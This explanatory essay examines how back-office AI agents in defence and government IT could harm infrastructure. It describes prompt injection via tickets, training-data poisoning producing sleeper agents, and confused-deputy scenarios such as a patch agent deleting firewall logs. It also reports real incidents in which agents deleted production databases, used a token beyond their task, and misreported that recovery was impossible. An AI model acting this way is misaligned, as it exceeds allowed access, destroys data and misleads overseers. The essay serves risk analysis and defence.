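# How AI in back-office and IT work can put civil and defence infrastructure at risk

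## Back-office AI and the systems behind it

Back-office AI is artificial intelligence that an organisation uses for internal support work, such as helping staff with computer problems, tidying data, buying supplies, filling in forms and writing code. Armies, government departments, water companies and hospitals all do this work, and many now use AI for part of it. Most of it is routine, and a mistake usually wastes an afternoon of someone's time. However, the people who run pumps, hospital wards and supply depots may also use the accounts, databases and software that this work involves.

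### Terms

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues the text it is given. A chatbot shows that output to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A tool is any function that the surrounding program runs when the model's output calls for it, such as a database search, an email sender or a command that unlocks a user account.

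*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, divides an agent into a model, tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning workflow. It also lists privileges among an agent's key attributes. A privilege, or permission, is the right to read, change or run something through an account or key. A chatbot with no permissions can still mislead a reader, but it cannot alter a record.

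Information technology (IT) handles data, while operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps and switches. In a water company, IT includes the email, payroll and list of repair jobs, and OT includes the controllers that open and close valves. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health and communications whose disruption would seriously harm the public. It depends on both IT and OT, and back-office AI is normally part of the IT.

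### The jobs

The typical job is handling IT tickets, the requests for help that staff file with a service desk. ITPro's *Helping the helpdesk* describes the older routine, in which a user submitted a ticket and someone in the IT team eventually fixed the problem. An agent can instead work out the steps and carry them out itself. Such jobs include sorting tickets, unlocking accounts, resetting passwords and installing software updates. For updates, the agent needs write access to the machines involved.

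Data work is less visible, and there is a lot of it. Two databases rarely describe the same spare part in the same way, so someone has to reconcile them before planners can rely on either. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the armed forces, handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested "reconciling supply and maintenance updates" as a natural use of the military's ChatGPT for logisticians.

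Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) gives examples of the last two uses, purchasing and programming. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency used generative AI to draft statements of work, the documents that tell a contractor what to deliver, in hours instead of weeks. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a database for managing personnel and accounts in three months instead of several years. The Pentagon supplied both examples and presumably chose favourable ones.

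The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. People disagree about whether ordinary office work qualifies.

### One ticket from start to finish

Suppose a technician at a water company opens the help page and types, "I cannot log in to the maintenance system." That system is a database that records which pumps are due for service and who last worked on them. The database is part of the company's IT, while the pumps are operational technology (OT).

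The ticket goes into a ticketing platform, which the company probably rents from a software firm as a cloud service. Untrusted text enters here. The company may know who can file a ticket, but it does not control what they write, and a ticket can also include a pasted error message or a forwarded email originally written by a stranger.

The agent's program now assembles the model's input from the company's standing instructions (which might allow the agent to unlock accounts but not to create them), the text of the ticket, a list of the available tools and perhaps an article from the help library. The model receives all of this as one run of text, so a sentence planted in a ticket can sometimes work as an instruction. Security specialists call this attack prompt injection. Unless the company runs its own model, the program sends the input to computers operated by the model's supplier or a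 cloud firm.

The model returns a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its fields, in this case to look up an employee's account. The program runs the lookup through a connector, software that links the agent to the identity system. That system is the company's register of accounts and what each one may open. So far the agent has used only its permission to read.

The lookup shows that the account locked itself after several wrong passwords. The technician would have seen the same refused login if the password had expired or the account had never been on the maintenance system's access list, but some remedies are considerably more consequential than others. Unlocking the account restores a right the technician already had. A password reset gives control of the account to whoever receives the new password, so somebody has to verify who is asking. Adding the account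 to the access list grants a new right.

In this case the model's next output calls the unlocking tool. The program sends the command to the identity system with a key that belongs to the agent's own account. The identity system checks whether that account may unlock users and, since it may, changes the record. The agent uses its own write permission here, because the technician has no rights over accounts. The identity system does not receive the ticket, so it cannot check whether the command was a sensible response to it.

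The agent then posts a reply and closes the ticket. No one on the IT team is involved unless the company requires someone to approve the unlock first. Outside firms may well have supplied the ticketing platform, the model, the connector and the identity system, and each firm can change its product through an update.

Service desks in the US armed forces already do parts of this. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* describes generative AI in the help desk for the software that tracks the Army's budget and global supply chain. The rollout took place one system at a time, in January, March and April 2026, according to the copy of the article on DVIDS, the military's media service. The AI answers users' questions and automates responses for common fixes, which makes it closer to a chatbot than to the invented agent above. Human analysts concentrate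 on the complex tickets.

Hanscom Air Force Base's *Enhancing DAF IT support through AI Innovation* describes an Air Force virtual agent that can look up a device's software and recent history, offer a replacement or book a technician. Few people used it at first. By January 2025 the service desk had taken more than 81,000 calls and 73,000 tickets, but only about 1,500 virtual chats, roughly one contact in a hundred. According to Joint Base San Antonio, a newer assistant, EVA, answers IT questions and passes the user to a human when it cannot solve the problem.

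The Defense Logistics Agency has gone further towards letting software act. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the agency's virtual agent can tell customers the status of an order, cancel it or place it again. A mistaken cancellation or reorder changes what the supply system sends to a unit. Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's part of the military network, is also building what its commander calls an agent workforce. He said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that a human checks all of the agents' work for now. The command intends to increase their autonomy gradually.

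### How widespread the use is

The fullest public figures are for GenAI.mil, the portal through which the US Defense Department (the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) offers its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A Google executive told Nextgov that it gained 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month. By April 2026 the Pentagon's chief data officer counted more than 1.3 million active users among up to 3 million people with access. Kelley (2026) reported on 2 July that the portal had almost 1.7 million users. Graham (2026) reported on 24 September, citing a senior defence official, that more than 2 million people had used it in one week.

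These numbers do not all measure the same thing. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Later that month, a notice from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) put the number of people who had ever used the portal at over 1.6 million. Both can be true only if nearly everyone who had tried the portal used it daily, so Michael's figure is more likely a count of people who had tried it. The September figure covers a single week and is better evidence of regular use.

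Senior leaders encouraged this growth. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote to the whole workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). Staff cuts also contributed. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), a senior research official describes a team that had lost people but still owed Congress a report. He told them to use the portal and do their best.

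Much of the use officials describe is chat and drafting. Michael's examples were job descriptions and a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August 2026. The Department of War describes ChatGPT's core features as chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all of these models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. The military ChatGPT runs in an environment separate from the commercial one. A former official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds such environments while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model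 might get out.

The portal added agents in March 2026 through Agent Designer, a Google product that builds an agent from a plain-language description. In *Gemini for Government*, written for Google, Kelly (2026) suggested using agents for meeting notes, award submissions and project checklists. The Department of War's notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, adds that agents can draw on various data sources and that their makers can share them with colleagues for immediate use.

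Within five weeks, staff had built over 103,000 agents, an official told Breaking Defense. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) also reports 1.1 million sessions in all and about 180,000 a week, where a session is one use of one agent by one person. That is fewer than two sessions per agent per week. Even if a different person had started every session, only about one in seven of that month's 1.3 million users would have run an agent in a given week. Later counts are less precise. CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents on 23 June, but a week later its head spoke of more than 100,000, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*.

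An "agent" in these counts does not necessarily have the powers of the one in the invented ticket, either. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates for a human to review. The officials have not said how many agents can change a record in another system, or with whose permissions. The split between chat, drafting agents and agents with such access matters more to the safety of infrastructure than the total number of users, but it appears to be unpublished.

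The nearest civil comparison is the internal IT help desk of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national health service for veterans. GovCIO Media's *AI Backs the Largest Internal Help Desk in Government* says the desk handles more than two million requests a year "with the help of automation and AI". That figure does not show what share of the requests AI resolved. A more precise figure exists for a public-facing service. *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Transportation Security Administration's agent handles that many conversations, and that its supplier, Salesforce, says 96% of inquiries never reach a human.

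In 2025, 41 US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times the total for 2023, and many of these were for back-office work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) took these figures from inventories that the agencies compile themselves, some more carefully than others. Of the uses with a stated deployment stage, nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier. Contractors wholly or partly developed 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies named a developer.

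## The argument that routine AI endangers infrastructure

In 2024 the Financial Times published an article that the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry, lists as "AI admin tools pose a threat to national security". Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced that year that US national security bodies could use their models, and AI warfare was already controversial. The article was about more mundane uses of AI in communications, coding, IT tickets and data processing. It argued that "even banal applications can introduce risks", and that the ease with which the military was deploying them could compromise the safety of civil and defence infrastructure.

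The word "ease" matters because the warning holds if people install a ticket assistant without much thought on a network where it can reach something valuable, even if the assistant is not dangerous by design.

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) explain the reasoning more fully in *Mind the Gap*. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West work at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker works at Signal, the messaging service. They write mostly about the use of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, in intelligence, surveillance and the choice of targets. They argue that a military that adopts commercial foundation models gives its enemies new ways to attack both its AI systems and "the defense infrastructures they interface with". Much of this reasoning would also apply to a help desk, though some steps apply better than others.

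Together, the article and the paper support an argument with four premises:

1. Routine AI tools receive access that matters.
2. Someone can misuse that access through the tool's inputs, data or suppliers, or the tool can fail unaided.
3. The damage can reach infrastructure or military operations.
4. Because organisations class the tasks as low-risk, they do not apply the checks that would catch these problems.

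The conclusion is that organisations should keep such systems apart from commercial models. It depends heavily on the fourth premise. If organisations did apply the right checks, they would find and change most of the dangerous arrangements, and the other three premises would describe a hazard they already manage.

### Access that matters

An agent that does IT work needs some access to IT systems. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site, reported in March that agents with access to a user's computer, files and online services were becoming popular with developers and IT workers. One of them, OpenClaw, is open-source and runs on the user's own machine, so an employee can presumably install it without going through the purchasing process that would alert a security team.

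However, a lot of office AI has very little access. Most of the GenAI.mil use that officials describe is chat and drafting. Organisations can also configure an assistant's permissions, so a water company can connect one to its library of help articles and nothing else. If most deployments are this limited, the argument applies only to a minority of agents, and "routine AI" is the wrong name for the problem.

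One reply is that even a tool that can only read data can do harm. According to *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024), prompt injection matters far more once a model can reach classified information, because a leak could endanger security personnel and civilians. Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on physics and defence policy, makes a similar point about unclassified material in Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*. He argues that people paste text into a chatbot, upload files and save projects until the collection is worth stealing. He compares them to the enthusiasts who posted restricted military documents on the forum of the video game War Thunder to win arguments about weapons. The War Thunder leaks are evidence about people's habits, and Cody accepts that the Pentagon's AI rollout has not yet led to a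 catastrophic breach.

Access also tends to grow. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) told every part of the US military to catalogue its data and the ways to access it. The department's AI office, CDAO, must still follow security guidelines when it releases data, but anyone who refuses its request for data must now justify the refusal within seven days.

A breakdown of the Pentagon's agents by what they can read, what they can change and whose account they use would largely settle the matter, but it is missing.

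### Misuse and failure

Khlaaf and colleagues describe in most detail how people could attack a model. An attacker can write inputs that get past a model's safety filters or make it produce errors. Companies train models on enormous collections of web pages, so an attacker can also plant corrupted examples where a company will probably collect them. This might produce a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The people who label training data or score a model's answers could also compromise it by deliberately giving bad scores on chosen subjects.

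According to Khlaaf and colleagues, a lack of traceability is common to these attacks. Traceability is the practice of tracking and documenting everything that goes into a product during its development and manufacture, and military and safety-critical systems normally require it. A buyer of a commercial model cannot get a full account of the data and human labour that went into it, and so cannot rule out tampering.

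Suppliers can also change a model's behaviour after delivery. In comments to DefenseScoop that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf gave the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after xAI updated its standing instructions. She argued that a company or an adversary could push a model towards other views in the same way. An agent that began approving slightly more access requests would attract less attention than Grok did.

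Some failures can happen without an attacker. Khlaaf and colleagues write that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside the data they learned from. That claim is sweeping, and the technology has changed a great deal since 2024, but the premise depends only on the weaker claim that models make mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies wrote in May 2026 that language models "quite often make mistakes" and may fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions.

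A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that the risk is large in practice. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research as showing that it is always possible to construct attacks that work across all existing foundation models. Even if that is right, we would still not know how often such an attack succeeds, whether an outsider can get it into a government network, or whether the agent could do anything harmful if the attack worked. The military ChatGPT's separate environment may keep some attackers out. Human clerks also fall for tricks, and ordinary software has flaws.

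A separate environment can keep outsiders from logging in and data from leaking out, but it does not remove faults the model acquired in training. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, identify the lack of separation between commercial and military models as a source of supply-chain risk. Staff also bring outside text into the environment whenever they ask a model to summarise an email or a contractor's document.

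Khlaaf and West also reject comparisons with human error in defence and other safety-critical settings, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This objection is less convincing for a help desk. If callers can talk human technicians into resetting the wrong password, it seems fair to ask whether an AI agent makes that mistake more or less often.

The most useful evidence would come from attacks on agents as organisations have installed them, with the defences switched on and the attackers free to adapt. Testers would need to report what each successful attack allowed them to do, because getting a help-desk agent to unlock an administrator's account is more serious than getting it to write offensive text. Error rates on real tickets and records would cover failures that involve no attacker.

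### From the office to infrastructure

*Mind the Gap* gives less support to the claim that damage spreads from office systems to infrastructure. A wrong answer from a ticket assistant has to pass through an account, a database or a shared service before it affects a pump or a supply convoy, whereas a wrong answer from a model that helps to choose targets is close to a military action. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that connected infrastructure becomes more exposed, but they do not trace a case from a help desk to a physical failure.

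AI Now Institute's *The Rush to A.I. Threatens National Security* extends the warning to critical infrastructure in general, on the grounds that current AI relies on sensitive data and has basic technical weaknesses. Khlaaf and West also describe a slower risk that requires no attack. Military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones and vice versa, so if armed forces get used to accepting unreliable AI, regulators of energy or policing may eventually accept it too. This forecast about institutions would take years to check.

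Engineers have long known that office computers fail, and many operators separate them from the systems that control equipment. An attacker who takes over the ticketing platform may therefore gain little else. This separation is probably the strongest reason to doubt the whole argument, since most office mistakes do not stop the water supply.

Staff share information even where the IT and OT networks are separate. Maintenance crews, for example, use a repair list to decide where to go. If an AI agent wrongly marks a worn pump as recently serviced, the pump may fail even though no one touched its controller. The critics therefore need to show only that physical work relies on office records and services, not that an attacker can cross from IT to OT.

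Past incidents can show how often an office failure has interrupted a physical service, whether or not AI was involved. Exercises could test the part specific to AI by giving a team control of a back-office agent and seeing how far it gets. If teams repeatedly failed to get beyond the office network, and operators repeatedly caught the records the teams corrupted, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

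### The low-risk label

Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had awarded contracts to four commercial AI suppliers faster than testing and risk assessment normally allow. The department had also halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of military systems under realistic conditions. Khlaaf and West similarly criticise Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate foundation models for defence. They say it assessed general capabilities instead of applying established safety standards, and ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

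This is evidence of inadequate checks, but it does not quite support the premise. The contracts were for "critical national security challenges", which nobody would class as low-risk, and Task Force Lima was not mainly about office work. The hurry seems to explain the missing tests better than a low-risk label does. Khlaaf also accepts that some experimental and research projects might not need full testing or risk assessment. An organisation could argue that the same exemption is reasonable for a tool that drafts meeting notes.

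Office tools do undergo some checks. GenAI.mil's models, for example, are accredited for sensitive data. The critics therefore have to show that the existing checks miss something important, which is harder than showing that there are none.

They have two replies. The first is that a tool can become riskier after it has been assessed. For example, an official classes a tool as low-risk when it answers questions from a help library, and six months later someone connects it to the account system. The description of the tool's job has hardly changed, so nobody asks for a new assessment.

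*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in January 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a gap in responsibility between two professions. The specialists who protect organisations against untrustworthy staff are "mostly not thinking about AI", while AI experts are mostly not thinking about insiders. An AI agent with its own account is something like a new employee whom neither group has vetted.

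Khlaaf and West's history of risk analysis helps explain what "low-risk" should mean. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found the field, held that experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. To call a use of AI low-risk is to claim that its measured risk falls below an agreed threshold, the level above which someone must act. Khlaaf and West argue that no agreed threshold exists for AI in defence, and that the companies selling the technology have in effect been setting their own.

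Researchers could check whether the premise is true by reading the approval files for ordinary office tools. These should record how officials classed each tool, which tests they ran or waived, and whether anyone reviewed it when its permissions changed. A sample of a few hundred files from one large department would be far more informative than further argument about weapons contracts.

### Separation from commercial models

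Khlaaf and colleagues cautiously conclude that it "may be necessary to insulate" military AI systems from commercial foundation models, and they recommend studying whether a military can build its own models without commercial sources. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, as saying that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases". If "operational" means front-line, her advice does not cover office work.

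They also concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that attackers could still extract data from it by studying its answers. Separation also addresses only part of the argument. It would help with untraceable training data and with suppliers who change their products, but it would do little about excessive access. A model built by the Navy could also follow an instruction hidden in a ticket and reset passwords if it had the right to do so. It is therefore possible to accept all four premises and prefer a different remedy, such as keeping the commercial model and taking away the access.

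### The case for speed

The US Department of War has taken nearly the opposite course. Its AI strategy, dated 9 January 2026, was one of three coordinated memoranda that preceded a speech by Pete Hegseth on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the side that learns fastest will win. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

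The strategy explicitly covers office work. Two of its seven leading projects are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which is supposed to produce a playbook for the "rapid and secure" deployment of agents in the department's internal work. The department therefore still aims for security, but it treats many existing procedures as obstacles. Hegseth lists authorisations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Measures of use and mission impact will largely decide which AI projects keep their funding.

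There is a reasonable case for using more AI and approving new models faster. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael believes the department has historically used too little AI. The harm from using too little does not appear in any list of security incidents. A supply office without AI still has mismatched records and a backlog of tickets, and some of those tickets may concern security updates. Hegseth also describes new models as "more robust every day". If he is right, a slow approval process could leave staff with weaker models.

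The memorandum does not estimate either risk, however, so its central comparison is a judgement. It also weighs the risk of delay only against that of imperfect alignment, and leaves out security failures such as a stolen agent account or a corrupted software package, which a rival in the race could exploit. Khlaaf and West argue on these grounds that speed may weaken the United States against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects to the framing itself, arguing that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, ordinary regulatory choices start to look like questions of national survival and almost any regulation looks too dangerous to adopt.

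### Ordinary IT risk and the benefits for defenders

Another response is that none of these risks is specific to AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to this view when they write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". They advise organisations to handle AI within their established cyber security frameworks, on the grounds that it runs on the same networks and faces many of the same threats as other software. If they are right, a competent security team already knows most of what it needs to do, starting with giving each account only the rights it needs.

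The agencies do not claim that existing frameworks are enough. They describe the relevant standards as immature and note that rules written for human staff do not always suit agents. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) also accepts that conventional cyber security is necessary, but adds that few organisations are thinking seriously about AI systems as potential insiders. The disagreement is therefore about how much is missing from the frameworks.

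Agency heads from the five countries behind that guidance also urged companies to adopt AI models to strengthen their cyber defences, The American Conservative reported. They warned that AI is increasing the "speed, scale and sophistication" of attacks, which implies that companies that don't adopt it will have older tools than their attackers.

This supports using AI for security work, such as finding flaws before an attacker does. It is weaker support for using an agent to process purchase orders, because that agent adds exposure without defending anything. Showing that AI protects an organisation more than it exposes it would require figures for both attacks prevented and attacks enabled, preferably from the same organisations.

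### What "low-risk" refers to

The five countries' cyber agencies are more cautious about agents than the Department of War, although the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote their guidance, belongs to that department. The agencies tell organisations to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks, expand in small steps and never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop it. They would put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

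This advice depends on someone correctly separating low-risk tasks from higher-risk ones, and the critics' fourth premise is that organisations get this wrong. Suppose a water company decides that password resets are low-risk because each one is trivial. It can then believe it is following the agencies' main recommendation while installing the kind of agent that worries the critics.

The agencies write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk", and in one of their example scenarios the attacker gets in through a low-risk tool. Resetting a control-room engineer's password is the same task as resetting a canteen worker's, but the consequences of a mistake are very different.

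The guidance makes most sense if "low-risk" describes everything an agent could do with its permissions, rather than the job its owner intends it to do. The agencies' advice to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility supports this reading. On this reading, the agencies agree with the critics on many points, and their rule is much stricter than it sounds. It would exclude an agent that can reset any password in the company, even if every ticket it has received was routine.

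The looser reading, in which a task is low-risk because it is routine, would permit most back-office AI without answering the critics' objection. The agencies let each organisation decide which tasks are low-risk. In the US military, the officials who decide this are also under orders to remove anything that slows deployment.

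## Permissions and how a routine task gains the power to do damage

A routine task can carry a serious risk when the risk is judged by everything the agent's permissions allow it to do. Task risk is the harm that follows when an agent does its intended job badly. Access risk is the harm that could follow from anything its permissions allow, including actions nobody asked for.

### Three tools on one help desk

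A summariser that can only read tickets and show a technician a shorter version can fairly be called low-risk, as long as nobody gives it another tool. If a summary is bad, the technician misunderstands a problem and loses some time. Access to the tickets adds a little more risk because people paste passwords and customer details into them, but the summariser cannot change a record or send anything outside the company.

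A password-reset agent has a small task risk because a botched reset locks one person out for ten minutes. Its access risk covers every account whose password it can reset. If the company stops it from resetting administrator passwords, the access risk falls sharply and the task barely changes.

A patch installer, which puts software updates on staff computers, has some task risk, since a faulty update can stop a machine from working. Its access risk is much larger, because an agent that can write to any file on every computer can also delete those files or replace the security software.

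Rules that grant permissions by type of task need care. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes default standing permissions for routine tasks with low criticality and high reversibility, and permissions that adapt to the risk in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. A password reset might pass as routine because staff can reset the password again, but they cannot undo what someone read or sent while in control of the account.

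*SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose owner deliberately limits its authority, its connections and how far the consequences of a failure can spread. All three limits can change while the system's task stays the same.

### Blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it can reach with its own permissions or through other agents and systems that accept its requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in AI agents, describes methods that work this out from a permission graph, a map of which accounts can use which resources. Anyone with the map can follow the links out from the agent and list what it can reach.

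Suppose a company's help-desk agent has two permissions, to read tickets and to reply to them, and can send requests to two other agents. The records agent has five permissions, to read, add, edit, merge and delete entries in the equipment database. The identity agent has three, to unlock staff accounts, reset their passwords and add them to access lists. If both agents carry out whatever the help-desk agent requests, its blast radius is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 permissions, though the company's register of accounts would list only two for it.

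Cutting the link to the identity agent leaves 2 + 5 = 7 permissions. A count of permissions is only a rough guide to harm. Here it falls by less than a third, but the company has probably removed more than a third of the danger, because resetting a password gives access to a whole account, while adding a database entry does not.

The cut also works only if there is no other route. If the records agent can send requests to the identity agent, the help-desk agent may still reach all ten permissions in two steps. And if someone gives the records agent a sixth permission for an unrelated project, the help-desk agent's blast radius grows by one, even though nobody has changed the help-desk agent's own account.

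Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, an independent researcher's proposal, defines blast radius so that it can only shrink as agents pass work along. When one agent delegates to another, the second may use only the resources that both the first agent's scope and its own role include:

R(i) = R(i − 1) ∩ R_role(i)

Here R(i) is the set of resources the agent at step i of the chain can access, and R_role(i) is the set its role would normally allow. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and each session has a damage budget. The agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources in R(i) whose scores fit within the remaining budget. Neither the scope nor the budget ever grows, so an agent later in the chain cannot reach more than an earlier one.

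Under this rule, the records agent in the example could do nothing for the help-desk agent, because the two share no permissions. To allow any record changes, the company would first have to add them to the help-desk agent's own scope, where a reviewer could see them. However, the mathematics does not help in choosing sensible scopes or damage scores.

Muruaga also points out that permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Reviewers who assess permissions one at a time don't check these combinations, and ten permissions make 45 possible pairs.

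### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who has fewer. That person sends a request through a channel the program already accepts, perhaps as text hidden in a ticket, and the program carries it out with its own account, so they do not need to steal a password.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrates this with a fictional organisation that uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To save trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests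 to change contracts and approve payments beyond an ordinary user's permissions, without setting off an alert.

In a second scenario, a malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks a patch agent to install a security patch on every machine and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has write access to the whole file system, so it can install the patch and delete the logs, and it does both. Firewall logs record the traffic that entered and left a network, so they are among the first things an investigator would want.

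The agencies label both stories as scenario examples. Because the stories are not actual incidents, they do not indicate how often such things happen, but they show fairly realistically how several ordinary administrative choices can combine to create a serious weakness.

One of those choices is to grant too much access at the start. The agencies' examples of overly broad permissions include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Another is to leave permissions unchanged while the agent's surroundings change. In the procurement scenario, other agents begin to rely on the agent without the organisation ever deciding that it should influence them. The damage it could do grows, and nobody has scheduled a review.

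Organisations can also check an approval once and then reuse it. The agencies describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and keeps a stored record of what it may do. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps acting on the stored approvals, even for account changes that should need a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance calls the stored approval a stale "allow" decision. The system still accepts it because it was correct when it was made.

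These actions are hard to spot afterwards. An audit log records which account did what and when, and in the procurement scenario it shows a trusted agent approving a payment, as that agent does every day. The log is even less informative when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how one agent summarises the user's task and passes only part of the description to a second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The credential is valid, but the action may have little to do with what the user authorised. The paper calls this the transitive delegation problem. To discover it, an investigator would need the original request and every message between the agents, and an ordinary log of account activity may contain neither.

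### Damage without an attacker

Most of the known damage from agents has involved no attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 onwards. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing what its task called for.

The researchers then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. For each rebuild they made a matched control, identical except that it lacked the cause given in the report, and ran agents on both. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. This is good evidence that the hazards caused the harm, but the rates don't show how often agents fail at work, because every test was built around a hazard that had already led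 an agent to fail. The figure of 62 out of 72 needs similar caution, since a company notices a missing database sooner than a quiet theft.

In the best-known case, from July 2025, an AI agent from the company Replit deleted a live "production" database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using the agent to build an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025).

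The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of the cause. Its statements about the damage were unreliable too. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told Lemkin he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data. Masad announced fixes that included automatically separating development and production databases. Wang and colleagues tested whether the lack of separation explained the damage by rebuilding the incident as a bug-fixing job whose software tests used the live database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs. The live data stayed intact in all 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

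In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. According to WIXX's summary of the report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon disputes the cause of the interruption. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees also said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not sought a second person's approval.

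Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the incident briefly interrupted one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second outage. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes a company statement that an engineer had used "a role with broader permissions than expected".

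The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe too much access. One of Amazon's remedies was mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to production systems. Amazon's point about other tools is also fair, since a human with that role could have deleted the environment, although a human might have been less likely to try to repair it by deleting it.

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms, using a permission that nobody had meant to give it. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. Its founder, quoted by The Daily WTF, said the company had no idea that the token also allowed the deletion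 of data stored at Railway, its hosting provider.

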